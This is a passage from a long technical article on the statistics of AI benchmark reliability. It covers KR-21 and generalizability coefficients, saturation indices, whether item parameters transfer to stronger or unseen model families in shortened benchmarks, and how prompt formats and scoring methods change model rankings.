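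The constant-error rule instead keeps the error variance from the old group, which was about 1% of 225, or 2.2 squared points. The new observed variance is 1 squared point, so the new reliability would be 1 − 2.2/1, or −1.2.

The rule goes wrong because it keeps the error of models that scored around 60%. Lee and Harris describe a model of error, due to the psychometrician Frederic Lord, that treats a test's items as a random draw from a large pool. Under this model, a test-taker with x correct answers out of k has an error variance, in squared items, of

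x(k − x) / (k − 1)

As in the earlier 100-item example, error shrinks toward the top of the scale. KR-21 is the same model applied to a group, because it exactly equals 1 minus the ratio of Lord's error variance, averaged over all the test-takers, to the observed variance. In the example, the standard error of measurement falls from about 1.5 points in the old group to 0.7 in the new one. Reliability still drops a lot because the spread shrank by a factor of 15 and the error by only a factor of two.

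The rule can also overestimate reliability. Suppose early models average 10% on a hard benchmark of 100 items, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and later models average 50% with the same standard deviation. Because the spread is the same, the rule leaves the reliability at 0.76 by KR-21. Recalculating KR-21 for the later models gives 0.31, because measurement errors are much larger in the middle of the scale than near the bottom.

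The analyst should first calculate the error at the new models' score level, then compare it with the spread of their scores. When items are marked right or wrong, the KR-21 formula does both steps at once, using figures that most leaderboards publish.

How far KR-21 falls below KR-20 depends on the items. Suppose every model in the 95% group solves the same 900 items, and half of the models fail each of the other 100. The mean is still 95%, and if the standard deviation is still 1 point, KR-20 is 0.75 and KR-21 is 0.53. For these models, the benchmark is in effect a 100-item test. Lord's model treats as error the possibility that another draw from the pool might have contained more than 100 hard items, but this error cancels out when comparing models that all answer the same items.

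Lee and Harris describe a correction that Keats proposed in 1957, which multiplies Lord's error variances by (1 − KR-20) / (1 − KR-21). In the example this factor is about 0.53, so it roughly halves the error variance. The factor depends on how much the items differ in difficulty for a particular group, and it was probably different when the average score was 60%. The calibration models' factor may therefore be wrong for new models that have only summary scores, so it is worth getting the new models' answers to individual items if anyone has kept them.

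Neither formula covers errors from prompt formats or scorers, and disagreement between two graders need not disappear as scores approach the top of the scale.

### What happens among frontier models

Anand provides direct evidence on AI models by comparing all 42 systems with ten frontier models. The comparison covered MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard (another chatbot benchmark) and a fourth set of items. Anand made the fourth set by trying 71 questions on five systems and keeping those on which the systems' scores differed most.

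In the table below, the first two columns of figures show the share of score variation that came from differences between systems. The third gives the generalizability coefficient for 30 items and one judge with all systems included. The last is projected from the other three.

| Item set | Share, all systems | Share, frontier models | Coefficient, all systems | Projected coefficient, frontier models |
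|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 4.5% | 2.8% | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.1% | 4.2% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Screened items | 16.6% | 1.9% | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Arena-Hard | 19.2% | 15.7% | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The projection assumes that only the variance between systems changed. On the screened items, this variance was 16.6 parts in 100 of the total, and it has to fall to about 1.6 parts to make up 1.9% of the new total. The original coefficient implies an error variance of about 7.3 parts, so the projected coefficient is 1.6 / (1.6 + 7.3), or 0.18. If frontier models also disagree less from item to item, the actual coefficient would be higher.

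When Anand split the systems into random halves and ranked the screened items by discrimination in each, the two rankings correlated at 0.757, the highest of the four sets. This showed that the items could separate strong systems from weak ones in a new sample of the same kind. It did not show whether they could separate systems in a sample of strong systems alone, because random halves of a varied group are both varied.

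AlpacaEval 2's share hardly changed, so narrowing the group does not always reduce the share. Arena-Hard kept most of its share, which Anand considers consistent with its design. The Arena-Hard result deserves some caution, though, because Anand had only 17 items from it, compared with 30 or more from each of the other sets, and considers its estimate of variance between systems the least precise of the four.

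For two neighboring systems in the true top ten, Anand estimated a 45% to 49% chance that one judge would put them in the wrong order, and using three judges barely reduced it. The average true gap between such neighbors was only 0.010 to 0.013 points on a five-point scale. On MT-Bench with 30 items and one judge, the minimum detectable difference was 0.63 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.32 for the difference between two systems. A true gap of 0.012 is less than a twentieth of that standard error, so if the errors are normally distributed, the order would be wrong 48% to 49% of the time. Someone who picks the wrong system of the two loses almost nothing, at least on this measure, but first place is little better than a coin toss as evidence of progress.

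A smaller experiment in the same paper can be used to test the constant-error rule. Judges chose between each system's answer and a fixed baseline model's answer, and a system's score was the proportion of comparisons it won. When the judges saw the system's answer first, the variance between systems was 0.0874 and the coefficient for 24 items was 0.937. Removing the models from 2023 reduced the variance to 0.0432. The rule predicts that the coefficient would then fall to 0.88, and Anand's new estimate was 0.858. When the judges saw the baseline's answer first, the rule predicts 0.87 without the 2023 models, and the new estimate was 0.864.

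The rule did well here, probably because win rates ranged from 10% to 87% and no system scored at either end of the scale. This is a weak test because only nine systems remained, all of them from the original group. Still, it suggests that the simple correction can be adequate for AI models that score well away from the lowest and highest possible scores.

### Ranking models instead of configurations

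The spread can also shrink when the same data are used to answer a different question. Anand's 42 systems were 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. A coefficient for the 42 systems counts the difference between two configurations of one model as a real difference. That is right for somebody choosing a configuration to deploy, but most people who look up a benchmark score want to know about the model.

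On MT-Bench, 55.7% of the variance between systems came from different configurations of the same model. The share was 46.7% on AlpacaEval 2, 26.1% on Arena-Hard and zero on the screened items. To see the effect, consider the highest coefficient that a single judge could reach with unlimited items, which Anand calls the ceiling. For MT-Bench it was 0.600 across the 42 systems. This means that for every 1 part of variance between systems, there were 0.667 parts of error that extra items could not remove. If only 44.3% of the variance between systems reflects the models themselves, the ceiling becomes

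0.443 / (0.443 + 0.667) = 0.40

Anand's own estimate with models as the object was 0.404. For AlpacaEval 2 the ceiling fell from 0.706 to 0.567.

The scores, judges and items were all unchanged. Hardy, Azam and colleagues found a similar pattern for agents, where combinations of model and scaffold were much easier to rank than the underlying models. A reader using a published coefficient should therefore check what each row of the original table represented. If several rows were versions of one model, the coefficient may be too high for comparing models, even if the new models are as varied as the original ones.

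### How much saturation lowers reliability

A benchmark saturates when the best models approach its maximum score. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks between February 2019 and December 2025. It found that the top score on every major benchmark kept rising, and that benchmarks passed 90% at different times. The paper measures a benchmark's discriminability at a given date as the standard deviation of scores among models from around that date.

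This is a useful warning sign, but it accounts for spread and not for error. As the 1,000-item example showed, error also shrinks near the ceiling, so the same fall in spread can lower reliability less there than in the middle of the scale.

In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 15 benchmarks and calculated the discriminability of each benchmark. They divided the standard deviation of the models' scores by the mean, then multiplied by the square root of the proportion of model pairs more than two points apart. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, had a discriminability of only 0.16, with model scores from 49% to 87%, which the paper describes as a possible ceiling effect. AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, had a discriminability of 0.74, with model scores from 0% to 53%.

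Dividing the spread by the mean doesn't show that AIME 2024 is more reliable than MATH-500, because the result is lower for a benchmark with high scores and doesn't depend on the number of items. Suppose the models averaged 70% on MATH-500 with a standard deviation of 12 points, and 22% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 17, values that fit the published scores and ranges. KR-21 would then be 0.97 for MATH-500 and 0.83 for AIME 2024. The 38-point spread on MATH-500 is large compared with the error on 500 items, whatever the mean. MATH-500 would be less reliable only in a group of models that all scored near the top.

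A better measure of saturation compares the spread with the error. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did this for the five best models on each of 60 benchmarks. They divided the gap between the first and fifth scores by the gap's estimated standard error to get a ratio R, and defined a saturation index as exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. It was at least 0.7, which the paper calls high saturation, on 29 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 on 14 of those.

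These counts depend heavily on how the paper estimates the error. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. A benchmark of 1,000 items therefore counts as if it had about 32. If the first and fifth models score 97% and 94% on it, the standard error of the gap is 5.2 points and the index is 0.72, or high saturation. With all 1,000 items, the standard error would be 0.9 points and the index would be practically zero.

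The paper's sensitivity check shows the same thing on a larger scale. When the index was recalculated with the full number of items, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories, although their rank order stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for deciding whether a particular one can still separate the leading models. For that decision, the actual number of items is a better basis, and the models' answers to each item are better still. Even with the full number of items, the formula overestimates the error when ranking two models, because it treats their scores as independent although both models answered the same questions.

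The proportion of benchmarks with high saturation rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, as one would expect if more items mean less error.

Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models score about the same but well below the maximum. Reliability can be equally low in both cases, but they call for different decisions. If the five best models all score around 40%, one new model at 60% could restore much of the spread in scores, and therefore much of the reliability. If all five score around 98%, a better model can score only about two points higher, so the benchmark needs harder items before it can rank the top models again.

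## Checking item statistics on model families they were not estimated on

Even after a reliability coefficient is corrected for spread and score level, an item may not separate the new models as sharply as it did the calibration models. In theory, an item's parameters are the same in every group that the item response model fits, but testing whether it fits the new models requires their answers.

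Research on shortened benchmarks has produced many practical tests of whether item statistics carry over to new models. Running a model on thousands of items is expensive, so some developers select a small fraction of them using the calibration models' answers and estimate a new model's full score from that fraction. If the item statistics hold only for the calibration models, the estimate will be off, and anyone can measure the error by running the new model on the full benchmark.

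### How a shortened benchmark uses old item statistics

Two widely used methods date from 2024. Anchor Points groups items that the same calibration models tended to solve, keeps one item from the middle of each group, and weights it by the group's size. tinyBenchmarks fits an item response model and groups items by their estimated parameters. Its main version, gp-IRT, then blends the weighted average with the item response model's predictions for the items left out.

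Both methods give every new model the same items. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, instead choose each item in light of the answers so far, as some computerized exams do for students. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, works as follows:

1. Fit a two-parameter model to the calibration models' answers, which gives each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a.
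2. Give the new model a first item, which is the same for every model.
3. Estimate the new model's ability θ from its answers so far, holding a and b fixed.
4. Calculate how informative each remaining item would be at that ability, and give the model the most informative one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to a set number of items, or until the standard error of θ is small enough, and report θ as the score.

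The measure of informativeness in step 4 is the Fisher information,

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the predicted probability of a correct answer. It peaks when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability. Suppose the current estimate of θ is 1 and two items remain, both with a discrimination of 2. The first has a difficulty of 0, so P is 0.88 and the information is 0.42. The second has a difficulty of 1.5, so P is 0.27 and the information is 0.79. The method picks the second.

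Now suppose the new model belongs to a family for which the second item is easy, as if its difficulty were 0.5. The model's real chance of solving it is 73%. When it does, the method raises the ability estimate too far because it assumes that success was less likely. The standard error doesn't reflect this mistake, since it is calculated from the same item parameters.

Hofmann and colleagues calibrated the items of six benchmarks on 102 models and scored 2,802 combinations of benchmark and training checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training). They left the test models and their relatives out of the calibration. They judged each method by comparing a checkpoint's estimated rank on one benchmark with its rank by accuracy on another benchmark that tests the same ability. With 10 random items and plain accuracy, the two ranks differed by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random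 items with the item response model reduced this to 14.1, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1.

The drop from 20.0 to 14.1 is good evidence that item parameters can carry over, because it comes from the parameters alone and the calibration included no relatives of the test models. The evidence is narrower than one might expect from 2,802 results, because the checkpoints came from six training runs by three developers. Most were also unfinished models, so probably few were stronger than the best calibration models.

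Hofmann and colleagues expect problems with models stronger than those used for calibration. If no calibration model solved an item, its difficulty can't be estimated from the data, and all such items get the same maximum difficulty. A new model that beats every calibration model soon reaches these items, and the method can't rank them by difficulty. The researchers recommend refitting the item parameters regularly with newer models.

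### What happens when the new models are stronger

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods for estimating a model's full benchmark score from at most 50 items. It used 19 benchmarks, each with full results from at least 84 models. In one test, the methods were calibrated on a random 75% of the models and then applied to the other 25% as new models. In the other, they were calibrated on the weakest 50% and applied to the strongest 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

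| Method | Random split of models | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks (gp-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Corrected prediction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

A plain average doesn't use the calibration models, so its error hardly changed. Regression, which uses those models to estimate how answers to the chosen items relate to the full score, was among the best methods on the random split. With stronger models, its error was about three times that of the plain average. Adding items barely helped the regression. With 200 items, it was off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. Random error shrinks as items are added, so most of the regression's error must have been systematic error on strong models.

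The item statistics do not explain all of this. The regression used randomly chosen items, and its formula for turning answers into a full score failed. tinyBenchmarks relies more directly on item parameters, and it lost its advantage over the plain average but did only slightly worse. With stronger models, its error was 4.7 points, against 4.6 for the plain average. On this evidence, item parameters from weak models were of little use for strong ones but did little harm.

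The method in the last row, augmented inverse propensity weighting, beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even with stronger models. It predicts the new model's result on every item from the calibration models' results on that item. It then measures how far off these predictions were on the 50 items the new model answered, and corrects the total by that error. Because the correction comes from the new model's own answers, it protects against calibration models that predict the new model poorly. However, a plain average of 100 random items had an error of 3.1 points with stronger models, lower than any of the 11 methods achieved with 50 items.

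Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each new model was to the calibration models, using agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each solve 80% of the items and succeed independently, they agree on 68% by chance. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. For nearly every method except the plain average, errors tended to be larger for models that were less similar to the calibration models. This raises the question of whether a model of ordinary strength that is unlike the calibration models also leads to larger errors, which the strength test can't answer by itself.

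### An unseen family of similar strength

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) ran both tests in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, calibrating on 30 models and keeping 10% of the items. For the strength test, they drew the calibration models from the weakest 50% and tested on the strongest 30%. For the family test, they left all models of one family, such as Qwen's or Google's, out of calibration and tested on those. Each test has its own baseline because the family test omitted one of the seven benchmarks. The figures are again average errors in percentage points.

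| Method | Similar models, 7 benchmarks | Stronger models, 7 benchmarks | Similar models, 6 benchmarks | Unseen family, 6 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Anchor Points | 3.8 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| tinyBenchmarks (gp-IRT) | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Selected items with regression (mRMR++) | 1.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Corrected prediction (AIPW) | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

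Bowyer and colleagues' own method, mRMR++, picks items that are informative about the calibration models' total scores but overlap little with each other, then predicts the full score by regression. Its error stayed at 1.5 points when it was tested on a different model family. When it was tested on stronger models, the error rose to 10.5 points with calibration models from the weakest 50%, and was still 7.6 points with calibration models from the weakest 70%.

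Rankings followed a similar pattern. mRMR++ put about 8% of pairs in the wrong order with similar models and about 24% with stronger ones, where random items got only about 12% wrong. In the family test, mRMR++ did better than random items, misordering about 10% of pairs compared with 13%. tinyBenchmarks also misordered about 13%, so it ranked models from an unseen family no better than random items did, although it still estimated their scores better.

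A gap in strength therefore seems to be a bigger threat to item statistics than a change of family.

The family test could have been stricter. Its family labels appear to be the names of publishing organizations, such as meta-llama and ibm-granite, so a version of Llama that another company had trained further could have stayed among the calibration models. The test also covered only five families. The two strength tests are not independent evidence, because Bowyer and colleagues used leaderboard data that Zhang and colleagues had prepared.

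*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for new models, although it predicts scores on whole benchmarks, not on items. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two underlying factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. For each of 27 newly released models, they predicted the other scores using only five of the model's scores and data from before its release. The median error was 4.83 points, close to the 4.6 points for scores they had hidden at random.

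Their predictions were more reliable when the data included similar models, related benchmarks and recent releases. This may be why the new models were so little trouble to predict. A new release usually resembles the models of a few months earlier much more than the models at the top of a leaderboard resemble those in the bottom half. Still, the median error was 4.83 points, which is too large for choosing between two models three points apart.

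### Equal totals from different items

Similarity matters because models with the same total score can succeed on different items. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One version of Phi-3-mini solved 3,253 items and one version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 3,239. On 2,158 items, only one of the two was right. The two models' similarity is only 0.24 by the measure that Zhang and colleagues used.

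Two models of equal ability will often disagree by chance on items that each has an even chance of solving, so disagreement on 2,158 items doesn't by itself refute an ordinary item response model. The results on single tasks are harder to explain by chance. Phi scored 92.0% to DeepSeek's 56.0% on 250 items about the order of adjectives, but 21.6% to DeepSeek's 55.6% on 250 items about geometric shapes.

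A two-parameter model can't produce this pattern. Discrimination changes how much ability matters for an item, but the model with the higher θ always has the better predicted chance, on every item. Luo and colleagues used a latent space item response model (LSIRM), which adds a term for the fit between a model and an item:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ + e − d

Here e is the item's easiness, and d is the distance between the model and the item on a map estimated along with the other parameters. If two models have the same θ, the one closer to an item is more likely to answer it correctly. In a separate group of 100 models, adding distances improved predictions of hidden answers in all ten trials, even after allowing for each model's results on each task and type of correct answer. The hidden answers came from the same models and items, so this result supports the explanation but does not test it on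 new models.

One of the tasks, Web of Lies, shows how such an interaction can make a shortened benchmark misleading. A model called BgGPT solved all 122 items whose correct answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No." Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse, so the two models scored 49% and 51%. If the calibration models had all handled both answers equally well, their data would give no reason to balance the two kinds of item. The shortened benchmark could then contain 15 "Yes" items and 5 "No" items, on which BgGPT would score 75% and Hebrew-Gemma 25%.

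### Why random halves are an easier test

Many favorable results come from splitting one panel of models at random. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, did this with up to 470 models. For each method and subset size, they found the smallest difference in full-benchmark scores at which the subset ranked two models correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 items from BIG-Bench Hard, that difference was 6 points for Anchor Points and almost 15 for the other methods. With about 250 items, random selection did about as well as the other methods, and every method could rank models 2 points apart.

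They also chose items from one half of each benchmark and checked the rankings against the other half. The results were almost the same as when they chose from the whole benchmark, so the subsets had not merely fitted the quirks of particular items. This is evidence about new items but not about models from outside the leaderboard, because the models on both sides of the split came from the same one.

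Model strength also affected how useful the subsets were. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs scored within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam. No method could reliably rank such pairs with 25 items. This is because their scores are so close, and it would happen even if the item statistics carried over perfectly.

A random split can put the same model in both halves, and item statistics from the two halves would then agree partly because the analyst was comparing models with themselves. Anand's panel of 42 systems contained only 14 models. If those systems were split in half at random, on average about 11 of the 14 models would have configurations in both halves. For the screened items, the panel also included 23 repeat samples of its own systems, so one system could land in both halves under identical settings.

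Two random halves of a panel share no models, but they are similar to each other in ways that an unseen model family may not be. Both contain similar proportions of weak and strong models, from the same period and often from the same developers. If half of the panel descends from Llama, so will about half of the models in each random half, and any item that happens to suit Llama will look equally discriminating in both. Agreement between random halves shows that the panel was large enough to give stable statistics for models like those in it.

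### How many independent test-takers a panel contains

A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing base model further. Fine-tunes of one base model share most of what they learned, so they tend to fail the same items. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that the precision of item statistics depends mainly on the number of distinct models. Asking one model the same question again reduces noise in its answer but does not add another model to the sample. Their standard errors also assume that models are independent, and they acknowledge that related models can violate this assumption.

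Survey statisticians have a standard formula for a similar problem, in which people from the same household give similar answers. If n models come in families of m, and two relatives' results on an item correlate at r, the effective number of independent models is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Forty models in eight families of five are equivalent to about 13 independent models if r is 0.5, and to fewer than 10 if r is 0.8. If half of the models solve an item, the standard error of that proportion is 8 percentage points with 40 independent models and 14 points with 13.

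The value of r has to be estimated from the data, because related models can also differ a lot. Luo and colleagues compared two fine-tunes of Mistral 7B whose total scores differed by 17 items out of 5,761. On a task about humorous edits to names, one did about 30 points better when the correct answer was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C.

Analysts can account for model families without estimating r. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) calculated intervals for the correlations between benchmarks using 53 models from 31 families. They repeatedly drew families at random with replacement, kept every model in each family drawn, and recalculated the correlations. The spread of the results reflects the number of families, not just the number of models. The same procedure works for an item's difficulty or discrimination.

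### Running the check

The evidence supports testing item statistics separately on unseen model families and on newer models. Both tests need each model's answer to every benchmark item, with the same prompt format, scorer and language throughout, since translation can change the items themselves.

1. Record each model's base model and release date. Put a base model and everything derived from it in one family, whoever published it.
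2. Leave out one family, recalculate the item statistics from the remaining models, and choose the subset of items again. Choosing the subset before leaving the family out would let its answers influence the result.
3. Score the family on the subset and on the full benchmark. Repeat this for every family.
4. Pick a cutoff date, calibrate on the models released before it, and test on those released after it.
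5. Repeat both tests with many random subsets of the same number of items. Also leave out random groups of models of the same size as each family.

Choosing the newer models by date is better than choosing them by their benchmark score. If models all have the same total score, a model that gains a point on one item must lose a point elsewhere, so every item that varies correlates negatively with the rest of the test. Selecting models from a narrow range of high scores has a milder effect of the same kind, which can make good items appear to have stopped working.

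To compare item statistics, the analyst first puts both sets of parameters on the same scale, then compares the agreement for an unseen family with the agreement for random groups with the same number of models. Any extra loss of agreement comes from changing the family. A single family usually has too few models to give useful estimates of item discrimination, because with ten models the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.33. Pooling the differences over all the families helps.

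A company with only two new models can't estimate discriminations, but it can check the predicted probabilities. Suppose the old parameters predict that a new model will solve 70% of a group of 200 items, and it solves 50%. Chance alone would give a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of 20 points is a clear sign that these items work differently for this model. Checking each subject and difficulty level separately is worthwhile, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total.

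If the estimated scores of stronger models are all too low, the likely cause is the formula that converts answers into a full score. Bowyer and colleagues saw a mild form of this even with similar models, as their regression underestimated the best models and overestimated the worst. The chosen items may still be good, so the first remedy to try is a plain average of the scores on those items or a correction based on the new model's own answers.

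If there is an interaction between model family and items, a family does much better than predicted on some groups of items and much worse on others. Its average error may be close to zero, but its ranking against other families on the subset is wrong. No single adjustment to its score will fix that, so the analyst needs to include members of the family in the calibration or use a larger random sample of items.

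If the new models solve nearly every chosen item, or almost none, the subset is too easy or too hard to rank them. The old statistics might still be correct for the models they were estimated on.

The random subsets are the baseline for judging rankings. If the chosen items rank the models in an unseen family no better than random items do, the old statistics add nothing for that family, and random items are the safer choice. If both rank the models badly, the subset is probably too small or the models too close in performance, which would not count against the item statistics.

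Sometimes only a few items fail, with strong models doing worse on them than weak ones. The cause could be an interaction, or a mistake in the question or answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* used negative correlations with the total score, among other signs, to flag suspicious items, and up to 84% of the flagged items had evident flaws. A wrong answer key may go unnoticed with weak models, which miss the item anyway, until stronger models answer correctly and are marked wrong. Evaluators should therefore read the failing items before concluding that their statistics do not carry over.

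## Checking reliability across prompt formats

All the tests of item statistics so far kept the prompt format constant. The format is everything in a prompt apart from the question, such as the wording of the instructions, the labels on the answer options and how the model must present its answer. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, notes that papers, toolkits and vendors rarely share a standard format. People can therefore cite a reliability figure from one format to support scores from another.

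### Shared and unequal shifts

Suppose three models score 70%, 65% and 60% in one format, and 62%, 57% and 52% in a second. Every model loses eight points, so the order and the gaps stay the same. In a third format they score 58%, 62% and 51%. The average loss from the first format is again eight points, but the second model now leads.

The loss in score that models share when the prompt format changes is part of the format component, σ²(f). Differences between the models' losses count toward the model-by-format interaction, σ²(mf), and only this interaction can change the models' ranking.

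For a worked example, take a model variance of 4 squared points, a model-by-format variance of 9 and a residual of 1. An analyst who has run only one format can't tell the first two apart, so reliability looks like

(4 + 9) / (4 + 9 + 1) = 13/14 = 0.93

If the figure is supposed to hold for other formats too, the interaction counts as error:

4 / (4 + 9 + 1) = 4/14 = 0.29

If the analyst repeated the run, the two sets of scores would correlate at about 0.93 in the same format but only about 0.29 in a new one. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures reliability across formats.

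Averaging each model's score over ten formats divides the interaction by ten. It also divides the residual by ten, because each format is a separate run:

4 / (4 + 0.9 + 0.1) = 0.80

Reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take 23 formats. Ten runs in a single format would help very little because they reduce only the residual variance, and reliability over formats would be 4/13.1, or 0.31.

### Evidence that formats reorder models

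In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported accuracy differences of up to 76 points from formatting alone. Researchers have since used newer models and looked more closely at rankings.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to benchmark prompts without changing the correct answers. They added typos and extra spaces, padded prompts with quotation marks or newlines, inserted context such as personas, and paraphrased questions. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

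This percentage includes any swap, however minor. If two adjacent models out of six trade places, the rank correlation is still 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, roughly what two such swaps would produce. Quotation marks and newlines changed the rankings more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67, about what would result if the top model fell to fourth place.

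The size of each model's losses helps to explain the difference. Typos and other changes to words cost the eight models in the main comparison between 6.5 and 9.4 points, which is mostly a shared shift. Padding cost GPT-5 0.8 points, Claude Opus 4.5 1.9 points and Llama 3.1 8B 21.6 points. (These figures are each model's largest loss from any change of that type, averaged over six benchmarks.)

Romanou and colleagues also found that prompt changes account for about half of the variance in most open-weight models' results. They calculated this share separately for each model, from how often its answer to the same question switched between right and wrong, so it is not a model-by-format component. If a new format turns 50 of a model's right answers wrong and 50 of its wrong answers right, the model's score stays the same. If this happens to every model, the ranking also stays the same.

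In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that answer questions about images. They used 48 prompt formats, which combined four sets of option labels, four ways of punctuating a label and three ways of separating the options. On A-OKVQA, a general-knowledge dataset, the model LLaVA-OV went from second-to-last in one format to first in another, with a difference in accuracy of nearly 50 points. Rankings were much steadier on HRBench-4K, a set of high-resolution images.

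Rosenthal and colleagues controlled for the order of the options and found that failures to follow instructions did not explain the results. They traced part of the problem to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into the units a model processes. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the letter A is not a unit by itself, although the model has to answer with that letter. In such formats, accuracy was on average 43% lower for LLaVA-1.5 and 31% lower for LLaVA-OV, but no lower for Phi-4 or Qwen2.5-VL. Gemma-3's tokenizer always kept the letter separate. The same brackets therefore lower some models' scores for reasons unrelated to image understanding.

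An interaction is also less likely to reverse a comparison when the gap between the models is large. On V*Bench, another image dataset, GPT-5.2-mini averaged about ten points more than GPT-5.2-nano and beat it in all 48 formats. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL averaged three points more than the 7-billion version and beat it in only 41 of the 48.

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. The table shows the average scores in percent.

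| Prompting method | o3 Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard's standard prompt | 70.9 | 64.8 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 57.2 | 47.8 |
| Same instruction, new template | 73.2 | 65.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 59.2 | 49.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 72.7 | 69.4 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 |
| Reasoning, with selected examples | 73.1 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 64.2 | 60.3 |
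| Reasoning, with optimized instructions and examples | 73.1 | 69.8 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 62.1 | 60.4 |

Aali and colleagues ranked models using the standard prompt and then using each model's best prompt, and the rankings differed on five of the seven benchmarks. Some of these differences may be noise, because the highest of several scores tends to benefit from luck. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini went from 0.8 points ahead of Claude to 2.2 points behind, but the 95% intervals on the scores were about ±3 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini to 6.5 points ahead, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

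Yet the six averages are in the same order in every row of the table. An analysis of variance on these averages gives a variance of about 33 squared points for models, 8 for format effects shared across models, and 3.8 for the interaction between model and format, which includes noise. The coefficient for a single prompting method is therefore 33/(33 + 3.8), or 0.90. About nine tenths of the interaction comes from o3 Mini, which reasons by default and gained little from the new prompts, and Qwen3 4B, which gained up to 12.6 points. With only the three methods that prompt models to reason, the interaction falls to 0.4 and the coefficient rises to 0.98.

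### How much of the instability comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity found in earlier studies came from crude scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional method was log-likelihood scoring, which counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. As an alternative, they had the models write out their answers and used another language model to judge whether each one matched the correct answer.

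The next table shows how well the models' rankings agreed across templates, as an average rank correlation. Log-likelihood scoring was possible only for the four open models.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

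On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The log-likelihood results alone would suggest that the model was extremely sensitive to prompts.

This comparison changes more than the scorer. Models don't write answers under log-likelihood scoring, so some of the improvement may come from letting them respond normally. A language model judge also isn't essential. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that recognized equivalent expressions gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge.

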